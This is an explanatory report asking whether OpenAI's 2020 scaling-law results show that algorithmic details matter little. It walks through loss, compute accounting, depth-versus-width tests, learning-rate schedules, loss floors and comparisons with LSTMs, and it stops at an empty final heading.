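# Did the 2020 language model scaling results show that algorithmic details matter little?

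## What the 2020 scaling experiments measured

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. The AI company OpenAI published an influential set of them for language models in January 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that a model's error falls smoothly as the model grows, and that making the model deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly affects the error. Some readers concluded that performance depends mainly on scale and little on algorithmic details.

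Later measurements seem to contradict the 2020 results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small experiments and estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a factor of 2.83. The 2020 results and these later estimates can both be true only if they measure different things.

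### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model takes the preceding part of a text, called the context, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and an average word in their data took 1.4 tokens. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next.

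The score for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The loss is the average score over many tokens, and a lower loss means better prediction. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes the loss as average surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need to store the text with the model's help. Kaplan and colleagues used natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 nats on it, and one that gives it one in a hundred scores 4.6. Guessing blindly over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

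Some authors instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2.3 nats is a perplexity of 10, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The two measures carry the same information, and laboratories still use them to guide their work. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The 2020 paper had also left open whether a steady fall in loss brings a matching improvement on useful tasks.

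### Transformers, parameters and compute

Most of the models in the study were transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token in the context as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier positions into each position, with weights that depend on the content of those earlier positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, expanding its list (to four times the width in the standard design) and shrinking it back.

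Parameters are the adjustable numbers in all this machinery, and their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. In the standard design the attention part of a layer needs four square tables of width × width numbers. The feed-forward part needs two tables of width × four times the width. That makes 12 × width² per layer, so

N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2, has 1.47 billion parameters by the formula. The number of heads does not appear in the formula because adding heads only divides the same attention tables into smaller portions.

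The formula leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. In a big model they make little difference, adding about 82 million parameters, or less than 6 percent, for the GPT-2 shape. But a two-layer transformer of width 128, one of the smaller ones in the study, has about 0.4 million parameters by the formula and 6.6 million more in its embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings because the results became simpler. When they included them, loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size, but without them, models of different depths fell onto a single curve, apart from those with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions. Their finding about shape therefore applies to models with equal numbers of *non-embedding* parameters.

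Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, which gives 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again, 4N. For a run over D tokens the total is

C ≈ 6ND.

The study's standard training run had 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total, close to six passes over the data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. This estimate ignores the part of attention's compute that grows with context length, which is small unless the model is very narrow.

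Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that excluding embeddings also left out the computation in the final step, which turns the last layer's output into probabilities over the vocabulary. In their own set of models, this understated the compute by roughly 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smaller ones. The error matters most for the question of how to divide a compute budget, C, between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found 0.50 in the 2022 Chinchilla study. Much of this disagreement came from how the studies counted. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started from the Chinchilla results, recounted them without embeddings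 over the small model sizes of the 2020 study, and got 0.74 to 0.78.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older architecture, for comparison with transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. Anything it uses from earlier in the text has to fit into that memory, whereas attention gives a transformer direct access to every position in its context. The LSTMs fell behind the transformers on tokens late in the context.

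### The runs and the fitted laws

The training text was WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link needed a minimum score from other users, which served as a rough quality filter. The collection came to about 23 billion tokens, of which the team held back 660 million to measure the loss. Most runs used contexts of 1,024 tokens. The models ranged from 768 non-embedding parameters, the formula's count for a single layer of width 8, to 1.5 billion.

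Kaplan and colleagues summarized the runs with power laws, which have the form y = a·x^b. In a power law, multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a corresponding fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line. The line's slope is the exponent, which shows how fast loss falls with scale, and its height is the offset.

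For transformers trained nearly to the point where further training stops helping, on ample data, the loss in nats was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5 percent, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. The fit gives a loss of 4.3 nats (a perplexity of roughly 75) for the two-layer model of width 128 and 2.3 nats (a perplexity of roughly 10) for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which is nearly 4,000 times larger.

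The law for compute assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget:

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050,

with C in petaflop-days, units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This C is an adjusted figure. Nearly all the runs processed text in batches of one fixed size, which wastes some computation, and the authors estimated how much the same loss would have cost with small batches. The unadjusted data gave an exponent of 0.057.

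Because the exponent is only 0.050, small reductions in loss require large increases in compute. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. A change to a model or its training that lowers the loss by 3.4 percent may look negligible, but it has the same effect on the loss as doubling the compute.

A new method can lower the line or make it steeper. If it reaches every level of loss with half the compute, the line moves down but keeps its slope, and small and large laboratories both save half their compute. A method that makes the line steeper saves a larger fraction of compute as training runs grow, because the old and new lines draw apart.

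The straight lines cannot go on forever, because text is partly unpredictable and loss therefore has a floor above zero. The 2020 fits have no term for this floor. The 2020 paper noted that its laws for data and compute would contradict each other at around 10¹² parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of 1.7 nats, and guessed that the floor might lie near there. The Chinchilla formula includes the floor as a constant, 1.69 nats in the original fit and 1.82 in a reanalysis. (Pearce and Song call this constant the "offset", but in this report that word means the height of the line.) Once the floor is subtracted, the remaining loss falls much faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.178 in the Chinchilla data, so exponents from fits with and without a floor are not comparable. The 2020 formula also extrapolates less well than the Chinchilla formula. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage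 Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) refitted both to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters and tested them on runs with other ratios. On average, the 2020 formula accounted for 50 percent of the variation in loss and the Chinchilla formula for 78 percent, though some of the gap came from fits in which the fitting program had stalled.

### Shape, architecture and training recipe

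Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "other architectural details such as network width or depth have minimal effects". The word "architectural" is easy to misread, since width and depth are only a small part of what a language model developer decides.

A transformer's *shape* is the way its parameters are arranged, including the number of layers and their width. By the formula above, 48 layers of width 1,600 and 12 layers of width 3,200 both contain 1.47 billion parameters, so the two models differ in shape but not in size. The *architecture* is the kind of network, such as an LSTM or a transformer. The *training recipe* is everything else the developer chooses about training apart from the data, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and how to divide compute between a larger model and more tokens.

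Warmup is a good example of a recipe choice that looks minor. The learning rate sets how large an adjustment each training step makes, and developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run, a phase called warmup. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. Porian and colleagues found that this was too long for small models, some of which reached their ideal training budget before warmup ended. When they instead tied the length of the warmup to model size, without changing shape or architecture, the exponent for the best model size dropped from about 0.70 to 0.60, roughly halfway to the Chinchilla value.

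The 2020 study varied shape directly and over wide ranges. On architecture, it compared standard transformers with LSTMs and with a transformer variant that reuses its parameters. It tested the training recipe less thoroughly. The team tried many learning rate schedules on one model of 3 million parameters and judged the choice "mostly irrelevant", provided that the schedule had a warmup, a final decay and a large enough learning rate summed over training. But chance alone made repeated runs of that model differ by about 0.05 nats. At the loss that L(N) gives for a model of this size, 3.7 nats, lowering the loss by 0.05 takes about 30 percent more compute according to L(C), so the team could easily have missed an improvement of that size in single runs. They warned that detecting changes smaller than the noise requires averaging over several runs, and that they might have failed to tune some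 setting with an important effect on scaling.

Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, count both architecture and recipe as part of the algorithm. Their definition includes the move from LSTMs to transformers, activation functions, normalization, position encodings, optimizers, learning rate schedules and the split between parameters and data. They kept the ratio of depth to width constant in their scaling runs, so differences in shape did not contribute to the gains they measured there.

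## Depth, width and attention heads at a fixed number of parameters

A bigger transformer usually has a lower loss whatever its shape, so a test of shape has to compare models of equal size. Kaplan and colleagues changed one feature of the shape at a time and, where necessary, adjusted the width to keep N the same.

### Changing shape without changing size

A model has N ≈ 12 × layers × width² parameters, so if its width is halved, it needs four times as many layers to keep N fixed. GPT-2's 48 layers of width 1,600 would become 192 layers of width 800, and its aspect ratio (width divided by number of layers) would fall from 33 to 4. Aspect ratio therefore exaggerates how different two models are. At fixed N, a 40-fold range of aspect ratio corresponds to a 3.4-fold range of width and a 12-fold range in the number of layers.

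The feed-forward part of each layer needs a longer version of the formula. If the feed-forward part expands each token's list of numbers to r times the width, then

N ≈ 2 × layers × width² × (2 + r).

The standard design has r = 4, which gives a factor of 12. With r = 1 the factor drops to 6, and a model with the same number of layers can be 41 percent wider. With r = 16 it rises to 36, and the model has to be 42 percent narrower. Every change in r in the feed-forward test therefore came with a change in width.

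The number of heads was the simplest feature to vary, since it does not affect N. A model of width 1,600 could have 25 heads that handle 64 numbers each, or 10 heads that handle 160 each.

The models' parameter counts did not always match exactly. The six-layer model of width 4,288 has 1.32 billion parameters by the formula, 10 percent fewer than a model with GPT-2's shape. According to the law L(N), this difference alone would raise its loss by 0.8 percent. Kaplan and colleagues used L(N) as a baseline to correct for such small mismatches.

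### Losses within a few percent

The team ran the feed-forward test on models with 50 million parameters and the head test on models with 25 million, and plotted the results as percentage increases in loss. In all the shape tests, the loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. Changing the aspect ratio by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. Pearce and Song read the same graph as showing that model size did not alter this pattern.

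At the top of the size range, the six-layer model came within 3 percent of the loss of the 48-layer GPT-2 shape, although its aspect ratio (width divided by depth) was 21 times larger. Another billion-parameter model had 207 layers of width 768, an aspect ratio of 3.7. When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against N for all their models, from two layers of width 128 up to the billion-parameter models, the points followed one trend.

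The exceptions were models with extreme proportions or a single layer. A one-layer transformer can gather information from earlier tokens only once, while a second layer can work on what the first has gathered. The plot of loss against compute has a visible lump at around 10⁻⁵ petaflop-days, where the models go from one layer to two, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" excludes one-layer models from its fits.

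Kaplan and colleagues found that depth had no visible effect on how well models carried over to text unlike their training data. A benefit there might not have shown up in the average loss on text like the training data. They trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters, with a range of depths, on WebText2 and measured the loss on Wikipedia, two collections of books and Common Crawl, a broad sample of the web. The one oddity was a 12-layer model that overfitted the internet books, which they found surprising and did not see in any other experiment.

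The team changed one feature at a time, so these tests don't show whether a combination of changes would matter more than any of them alone. For most runs, they also chose the learning rate by a rule based only on N, though they suspected that the best rate might also depend on width. If it does, the shared rate suited some shapes of the same size better than others. Tuning the rate for each shape would be more likely to narrow the gaps between them than to widen them, so correcting this flaw would probably strengthen the finding.

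### Why depth seems to matter when embeddings count

The single trend appears only when N leaves out the embeddings. For example, a model with two layers of width 128 and one with eight layers of width 64 both have 393,216 non-embedding parameters, so by the 2020 finding they should have about the same loss. But the embedding tables grow in proportion to width, adding 6.6 million parameters to the first model and 3.3 million to the second. The shallow model therefore has nearly twice as many parameters in total, so the deeper model would seem to have an advantage on a graph of loss against total parameters.

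Researchers disagree about whether to leave embeddings out of the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues found a cleaner trend without them, inferred that the embedding tables could be made smaller without harm, and pointed to recent work that had done so. Pearce and Song cited evidence that embeddings hold meaningful information about language, and saw no reason to exclude them if they do more than convert tokens into vectors of the right length.

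Whether to count embedding parameters matters a good deal for the smaller shape tests. With 50 million non-embedding parameters, a model with 35 layers of width 347 has another 18 million embedding parameters, while one with 3 layers of width 1,186 has another 61 million. The shallow model is 1.6 times as large in total, so a reader who counts every parameter could take equal losses as evidence that depth helps. The choice makes little difference for the largest models, since the ones with 6, 48 and 207 layers have 1.54, 1.56 and 1.50 billion parameters in total. The 3 percent comparison is therefore stronger evidence, because it holds with either count.

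### Deep networks as collections of shallow ones

Kaplan and colleagues tentatively suggested that depth has a weak effect because a deep transformer might behave like an ensemble of shallower ones. An ensemble averages the answers of several models, so that their individual errors partly cancel. The idea came from Veit, Wilber and Belongie's study of image classifiers, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016).

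In residual networks, including transformers, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. A signal can go through or skip any block, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Veit and colleagues removed single blocks from a trained network with 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks, and in most cases the accuracy hardly changed. When they removed any one layer from VGG, an older design in which every signal passes through every layer, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing more and more blocks from the residual network raised its error smoothly, as one would expect when an ensemble loses members. They also found that most of the training signal in the 110-layer network came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

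If a deep network works as a collection of shallow ones, a shallow network with many parallel functions in each block should do as well. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested this with 1.7 million parameters in every network. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block misclassified 6.42 percent of the test images, while two versions of the 110-layer network misclassified 6.61 and 6.37 percent. Going down to eight layers raised the error to 7.37 percent, so added breadth could not fully make up for that loss of depth.

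These were small image classifiers, and in 2020 the extension to language was a conjecture. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues later tested it on language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) by tracking how much each layer changes the list of numbers that represents a token. If depth worked as a hierarchy, with each layer building more abstract ideas from the last, easy tokens should stop changing early. In Pythia-410m, only 0.4 percent of tokens did, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents. For the rest, the first and last layers made large changes and the middle layers made small changes of similar size. In deeper models each middle layer changed the representation less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The directions of successive changes were also only weakly related, which fits averaging better than a smooth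 step-by-step calculation.

The same study fitted a formula with separate terms for width and depth to about 200 training runs from the Chinchilla study. The width term fell with an exponent of 0.98 and the depth term with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. An exponent of 1 for depth means that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depth controls. Both depth and width matter in this account, which leaves the question of what happens when a designer trades one for the other at fixed N.

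Setting both exponents to exactly 1 gives a simple answer. The part of the loss that depends on model size is then

a/width + b/layers,

where a and b are constants. With layers × width² held fixed, this sum is smallest when the width term is twice the depth term, which happens at one particular aspect ratio, a/(2b), for models of every size. Kaplan and colleagues likewise concluded that width should grow in proportion to depth. At the best ratio, the sum falls as N to the power −1/3, close to the −0.34 in the original Chinchilla fit.

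The sum is also flat near its minimum, and doubling the aspect ratio from its best value raises it by only 6 percent. In the Chinchilla fit, a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 131 billion tokens has a total loss of about 2.3 nats, of which about 0.31 nats depends on model size. Doubling the ratio would therefore add about 0.02 nats, less than 1 percent of the total loss. At the two ends of a 40-fold range centered on the best ratio, the penalty would be about 4.5 percent of the total loss for the deep, narrow model and 7 percent for the shallow, wide one. This rough calculation gives somewhat larger penalties than the 2020 tests found, but it shows how depth and width can each matter even though a wide range of ratios between them gives similar results.

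### Learning rate schedules

Kaplan and colleagues also compared learning rate schedules, which are part of the training recipe rather than the model's shape. They tried linear decay, cosine decay (which falls slowly, then faster, then slowly again) and other faster and slower declines. The differences looked like statistical noise, except for schedules whose learning rate, summed over training, was too small.

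The finding had conditions about warmup and final decay, and it concerned only the shape of the schedule, not the size of the learning rate. The team found that large models needed lower rates to keep training stable. Their rule of thumb gave a rate of about 0.0012 for a model with 3 million parameters and 0.0003 for one with 1.5 billion. The rule gives a rate of zero at 12 billion parameters, so it could not work for much larger models, as the team pointed out.

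Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the effect of breaking the condition about the final decay. They set cosine schedules to last between 1 and 5 times as long as the run, so in the longer ones the learning rate was still high when training stopped. Schedules more than 25 percent too long clearly raised the loss. The 2020 study's standard schedule always lasted 250,000 steps. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the loss partway through such a run is higher than a model would reach with a schedule made for the shorter run, and that this made training on less data look worse than it is.

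That error seems to have had little effect on the trend in the best model size. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, with several learning-rate schedules. With the best learning rate for each model, the exponent for the best size was 0.49 without any decay, 0.46 with one cosine decay, and 0.49 with a separate decay for each length of run. Using a single learning rate for all five models changed the exponent more, to 0.58.

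There is a smaller dispute about how far the learning rate should fall. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a tenfold decay was only slightly better than a decay to zero, while a fivefold decay was clearly worse. *Straight to Zero* (2025) favored a linear decay to zero. Kaplan and colleagues had also seen an improvement from decaying to zero, but they left it out of their comparison because it tended to be a fixed gain near the end of training. The choice of schedule was thus "mostly irrelevant" only among schedules that a competent developer might already have used.

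### Equal size is not equal cost

Two models with the same N do not need exactly the same compute. The usual count of 2N operations per token for a prediction leaves out the work of comparing a token with the rest of its context. The fuller formula in the 2020 paper is

forward pass ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width.

Dividing the second term by the first gives context length / (12 × width). The number of layers cancels out, so at a given context length the proportion of extra compute depends only on the width and is higher for narrower models. With the study's context of 1,024 tokens, it is about 2 percent for the six-layer model, 5 percent for the GPT-2 shape and 11 percent for the 207-layer model.

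By contrast, the final step, which produces the probabilities over the vocabulary, takes more computation in wider models. It uses 2 × width × vocabulary size operations per token. The table shows both operation counts as shares of 2N.

| Layers and width | Aspect ratio | N (billions) | Attention over the context | Final step over the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 4,288 | 715 | 1.32 | 2% | 16% |
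| 48 × 1,600 | 33 | 1.47 | 5% | 5% |
| 207 × 768 | 3.7 | 1.47 | 11% | 3% |

Together the extras come to about 18, 11 and 14 percent, so at this context length the total compute per parameter differs by less than a tenth between the most extreme shapes. Hoffmann and colleagues count twice as many operations for this part of attention, which would double the percentages in the attention column. The lower count is right for a program that skips all comparisons with later tokens, because each token is then compared, on average, with only half the context. Compute per parameter would differ more between shapes at longer contexts. At 8,192 tokens, even by the lower count, attention would add 16 percent to the compute for the six-layer model and 89 percent to that for the 207-layer model.

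Models that use the same number of operations can also differ in speed, because a computer has to work through the layers in order but can split a wide layer among many processors. Kaplan and colleagues noted that this makes wide networks easier to run in parallel. Hoffmann and colleagues made their models slightly shallower than an earlier theoretical study recommended because shallower models ran faster on their hardware. When models of different shapes reach nearly the same loss, a developer can choose the shape that runs fastest on the available hardware.

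### How much compute a few percent of loss is worth

A loss within 3 percent sounds like a tie. On the graph of the shape tests, however, Kaplan and colleagues printed a conversion: it takes 22 percent more compute to make up for a 1 percent increase in loss. The figure follows from their law for compute. Since loss is proportional to C^−0.050, multiplying the compute by k divides the loss by k^0.050. To cancel a 1 percent increase, k^0.050 has to equal 1.01, so

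k = 1.01^(1/0.050) = 1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22.

Because of the power of 20, the compute needed to make up for a gap rises quickly with the gap's size. A 3 percent gap takes 1.03²⁰, or about 1.8, times the compute, a 5 percent gap takes about 2.7 times, and a 10 percent gap, the top of the graph's axis, takes 6.7 times. If the six-layer model trailed the GPT-2 shape by the full 3 percent, its shape wasted nearly half of its compute. That is far more than the difference between the two models in compute used for attention.

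Kaplan and colleagues calculated from the same fitted laws that a model 2.2 times larger than the best size for a given loss needs only 20 percent more compute to reach it. Making up for a 1 percent increase in loss from a poor shape therefore takes about as much extra compute as training a model more than twice the best size.

The conversion assumes that the developer spends the extra compute in the best way, mostly on a larger model. The amount needed is different for models trained nearly to convergence, as in the main parameter plot. For these models, L(N) has an exponent of 0.076, so cancelling a 1 percent increase in loss takes 14 percent more parameters, and 14 percent more compute if the number of training tokens stays the same. This is relatively little extra compute because such models are smaller than the best size for the compute they have used.

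The calculation can also be reversed to convert a gain in efficiency into a change in loss. Suppose a new method lets a developer reach any given loss with a third of the compute. At the old budget, the loss is multiplied by 3^−0.050, a fall of about 5 percent. On a graph of loss this would be as small as some of the differences between shapes, yet a developer without the method would have to triple the budget to match it. Even a 22,000-fold gain, the size of one published estimate of algorithmic progress since 2012, lowers the loss by only 39 percent under this law. A difference of a few percent may therefore be a tolerable error when predicting the loss of the next model, but it is too large to ignore when working out how much money a better design would save.

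### Noise between runs

Two runs of the same model on the same data end at slightly different losses, because the starting parameter values and the order of the training text are random. The 2020 paper gives two estimates of this variation, about 0.02 and 0.05 nats. For models of 25 to 50 million parameters, the sizes used in the head and feed-forward tests, L(N) gives losses of around 3 nats, so the noise is between 0.7 and 1.7 percent of the loss. Single runs could not reliably distinguish two shapes whose losses differed by 1 percent, although such a gap is equivalent to 22 percent of the compute. The 3 percent gap between the six-layer and 48-layer models is about 0.07 nats, well above the lower estimate of the noise but not far above the higher one.

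The same amount of noise in the loss also hides a larger difference in compute when the model is better. At a loss of 2.3 nats, a difference of 0.02 nats is equivalent to a change of about 19 percent in compute, and a difference of 0.05 nats to about 54 percent. Kaplan and colleagues believed that the noise was roughly constant across model sizes, which would make small improvements to large models especially hard to detect.

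Later measurements of the variation between runs are more encouraging. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss had a standard deviation of only 0.008 nats over five runs of a model with 300 million parameters, with settings tuned for 200 million training tokens. Changing only the starting values, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much variation as changing both. *Straight to Zero* also found little variation over five runs of a model with 111 million parameters, except at a constant, very high learning rate, where the loss sometimes jumped and did not recover. Some of the scatter in measured losses comes from testing each model on a limited sample of text. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separated this sampling error from the variation between runs and found that the sampling error shrinks as models grow and train on more tokens.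 High learning rates or small batches increased the variation between runs up to threefold.

The more runs vary, the more of them it takes to detect a small improvement. A change that saves 10 percent of the compute lowers a loss of 2.3 nats by about 0.012. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, it takes about 22 runs of each version for the gap to reach twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 0.008, four runs of each are enough.

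### The conversion when loss has a floor

All these conversions use the 2020 laws, which have no floor. The Chinchilla law for compute has the form

L = E + K × C^−γ,

where E is the floor, K is a constant, and γ is 0.178 in the reanalyzed fit and 0.155 in the original one. It is tempting to put the new exponent into the old calculation. That gives 1.01^(1/0.178), or only 6 percent more compute for 1 percent of loss. But the result is wrong, because γ describes how fast the loss *above the floor* shrinks, and 1 percent of the total loss is a larger share of that smaller quantity.

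If the loss has a floor of 1.82 nats, a model at 2.3 nats is 0.48 nats above it. A 1 percent increase in the model's total loss is 0.023 nats, or 4.8 percent of that gap, and canceling it takes 1.048^(1/0.178), or about 1.30, times the compute. With a floor, this multiplier depends on the starting loss. The table compares the two laws, using the reanalyzed Chinchilla fit for the law with a floor.

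| Increase in loss | Compute to cancel it, 2020 law | Law with a floor, from 3.0 nats | Law with a floor, from 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 times | 1.15 times | 1.30 times |
| 3% | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 5% | 2.7 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |

The two laws agree at a loss of about 2.5 nats. The 2020 conversion overstates the compute needed to lower the loss by one percent for weaker models and understates it for stronger ones. Pearce and Song found something similar when they generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law, over the small model sizes of the 2020 study, and fitted a law without a floor. They got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size. Over a limited range, a straight line approximates a slowly flattening curve well.

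The Chinchilla floor cannot be applied directly to the 2020 losses, because the two studies used different text and tokenized it differently, and both choices affect the loss in nats per token. Converting the 2020 shape results with a floor requires fitting the floor, the constant and the exponent together on the same runs.

The floor matters most for very large efficiency gains. In the law without a floor, a 22,000-fold gain would cut the loss by 39 percent, from 2.3 to 1.4 nats, which is below both Chinchilla estimates of the lowest possible loss. In the law with a floor, the same gain would cut the loss by about 17 percent, to 1.9 nats, and a threefold gain would cut it by about 4 percent. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in that distance could significantly improve a model's quality.

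## Transformers against LSTMs and the role of long contexts

Besides varying depth, width and the number of heads within one architecture, Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs. They trained LSTMs with one, two and four layers on the same text as the transformers, with the same 1,024-token context. At equal N, the LSTMs fell behind the transformers as the models grew.

### Where the LSTMs fell behind

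Later tokens in a context are much easier to predict than early ones, because a model predicts the second token from a single earlier token and the last from about a thousand. The average loss hides this difference, so Kaplan and colleagues also plotted the loss at each position. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on early tokens, but their loss stopped falling before about the hundredth token, while the transformers' loss kept falling to the end of the context.

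For each transformer, the loss at position T followed a power law plus a constant. The fit for the largest model in the plot was

2.3 + 5.4 × T^−0.62,

which gives 7.7 nats at the first token, 3.6 at the tenth, 2.6 at the hundredth and 2.4 at the last. For the smallest model it was 4.0 + 3.2 × T^−0.47. Kaplan and colleagues took the larger exponents of the bigger models as a sign that these models recognize patterns more quickly. They did not know where the power law came from. Correlations between distant words in a text may themselves follow a power law, or the cause may lie in the architecture and the way it learns.

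The LSTMs matched long-context transformers on early tokens, but this doesn't show that they would match a transformer built for short texts. The study also trained some transformers with contexts of only 8 tokens, and on very early tokens even modestly sized ones beat the largest full-context models, because they could use all their capacity there. Training with a long context apparently makes a transformer somewhat less accurate on early tokens in exchange for better accuracy on later ones.

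The length of training matters too. A transformer with 774 million parameters learned short-range patterns first and long-range ones later. A comparison that stopped early would probably have made the LSTMs look better.

### Fixed memory and direct access

An LSTM layer passes two lists of numbers from each token to the next, its output and an internal memory. Information from token 10 can help predict token 1,000 only if it survives 990 updates of those lists. A transformer layer instead stores two lists for every token, a key and a value. To predict token 1,000, the attention heads compare the current position with all the earlier keys and use the values of those that match.

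By a rough calculation, a four-layer LSTM with 100 million parameters has a width of about 1,770 and carries about 14,000 numbers forward from one token to the next, however long the text is. A 12-layer transformer of the same size has a width of about 830 and stores about 20,000 numbers per token, or about 20 million by the end of a 1,024-token context.

But limited memory cannot fully explain the LSTMs' plateau. At 16 bits each, 14,000 numbers could in principle encode about 14,000 tokens of random text, and the LSTMs stopped improving before the hundredth token. The more likely problem is learning what to keep. Most words never matter again, and an LSTM has to store a word before there is any sign that it will be useful, whereas a transformer can look the word up when it becomes relevant.

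Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) had already studied this weakness in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They shuffled, replaced or removed earlier words in an LSTM's context and measured how much its perplexity rose. The LSTM used about 200 tokens of context on average. Changing the word order made no difference beyond the most recent 50 tokens or so, which suggests that the LSTM retained only the rough topic of the more distant text. Adding a cache, which lets the model copy words from its recent history, helped especially with words from that more distant text.

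The 200-token figure is compatible with the plateau before token 100. The two studies used different text and different measures, and a vague sense of the topic could detectably change predictions without lowering the average loss much.

### What a plateau costs

The transformer fits can show roughly how much a plateau of this kind would raise the average loss. The estimate assumes a model that matches a transformer exactly up to token 100, after which its loss stays constant. This model is an illustration and doesn't represent the 2020 LSTMs, whose curves would not have matched the transformers' so closely. The table gives the mean loss over 1,024 tokens for three of the transformers in the plot.

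| Transformer's loss at position T | Mean loss | Mean loss if flat after token 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 + 3.2 × T^−0.47 (smallest) | 4.23 | 4.40 | 0.17 nats, 4% |
| 2.9 + 4.5 × T^−0.56 | 3.10 | 3.28 | 0.17 nats, 6% |
| 2.3 + 5.4 × T^−0.62 (largest) | 2.48 | 2.65 | 0.17 nats, 7% |

The gap in nats hardly changes with model size, but it grows as a percentage of the loss because larger models have lower loss. According to the 2020 scaling law for compute, making up for the plateau would take about 2.2 times as much compute at the smallest model's loss and 3.7 times as much at the largest model's. So LSTMs can fall further behind on a log-log plot even if their weakness adds the same number of nats to the loss at every size.

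Even for one pair of models, the gap between transformers and LSTMs also depends on the length of the test text. According to the fit for the largest model, the plateau does not raise the mean loss over 100 tokens, but it raises it by 2 percent over 256 tokens, 4 percent over 512 and 7 percent over 1,024.

### Transformers that reuse their layers

The 2020 paper also tested the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers several times in a row. Like an LSTM, it is recurrent, but over depth instead of along the text, and attention still gives it direct access to every token. Kaplan and colleagues tried versions that used their parameters two, four and eight times. These did slightly better than standard transformers at equal N but slightly worse at equal compute.

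The two results are consistent because a reused parameter counts only once toward N, while each use requires compute. A model that uses each of its parameters eight times needs about as much compute per token as a standard model eight times its size. That larger model would have a 15 percent lower loss according to the law L(N). Reuse would have to lower the loss by the same 15 percent to match the larger model, but it lowered the loss only slightly.

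Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, found a similar trade-off at the top of their size range. Their largest Universal Transformer, with 283 million parameters, had a loss of 1.67 nats. Interpolating between their standard transformers gives a loss of about 1.72 at the same number of parameters and 1.64 at the same compute. Their smaller Universal Transformers did worse than standard transformers in both comparisons. The largest one also had a feed-forward part more than ten times as wide as that of the next largest, so its better result may be partly due to that change as well as to scale.

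The measure of model size matters when the architecture changes. Two standard transformers of equal N use about the same compute per token at a context of 1,024 tokens. When a model reuses layers, compute per token can differ eightfold at equal N, so ranking models by compute can reverse their ranking by parameters.

### Offset, exponent and floor

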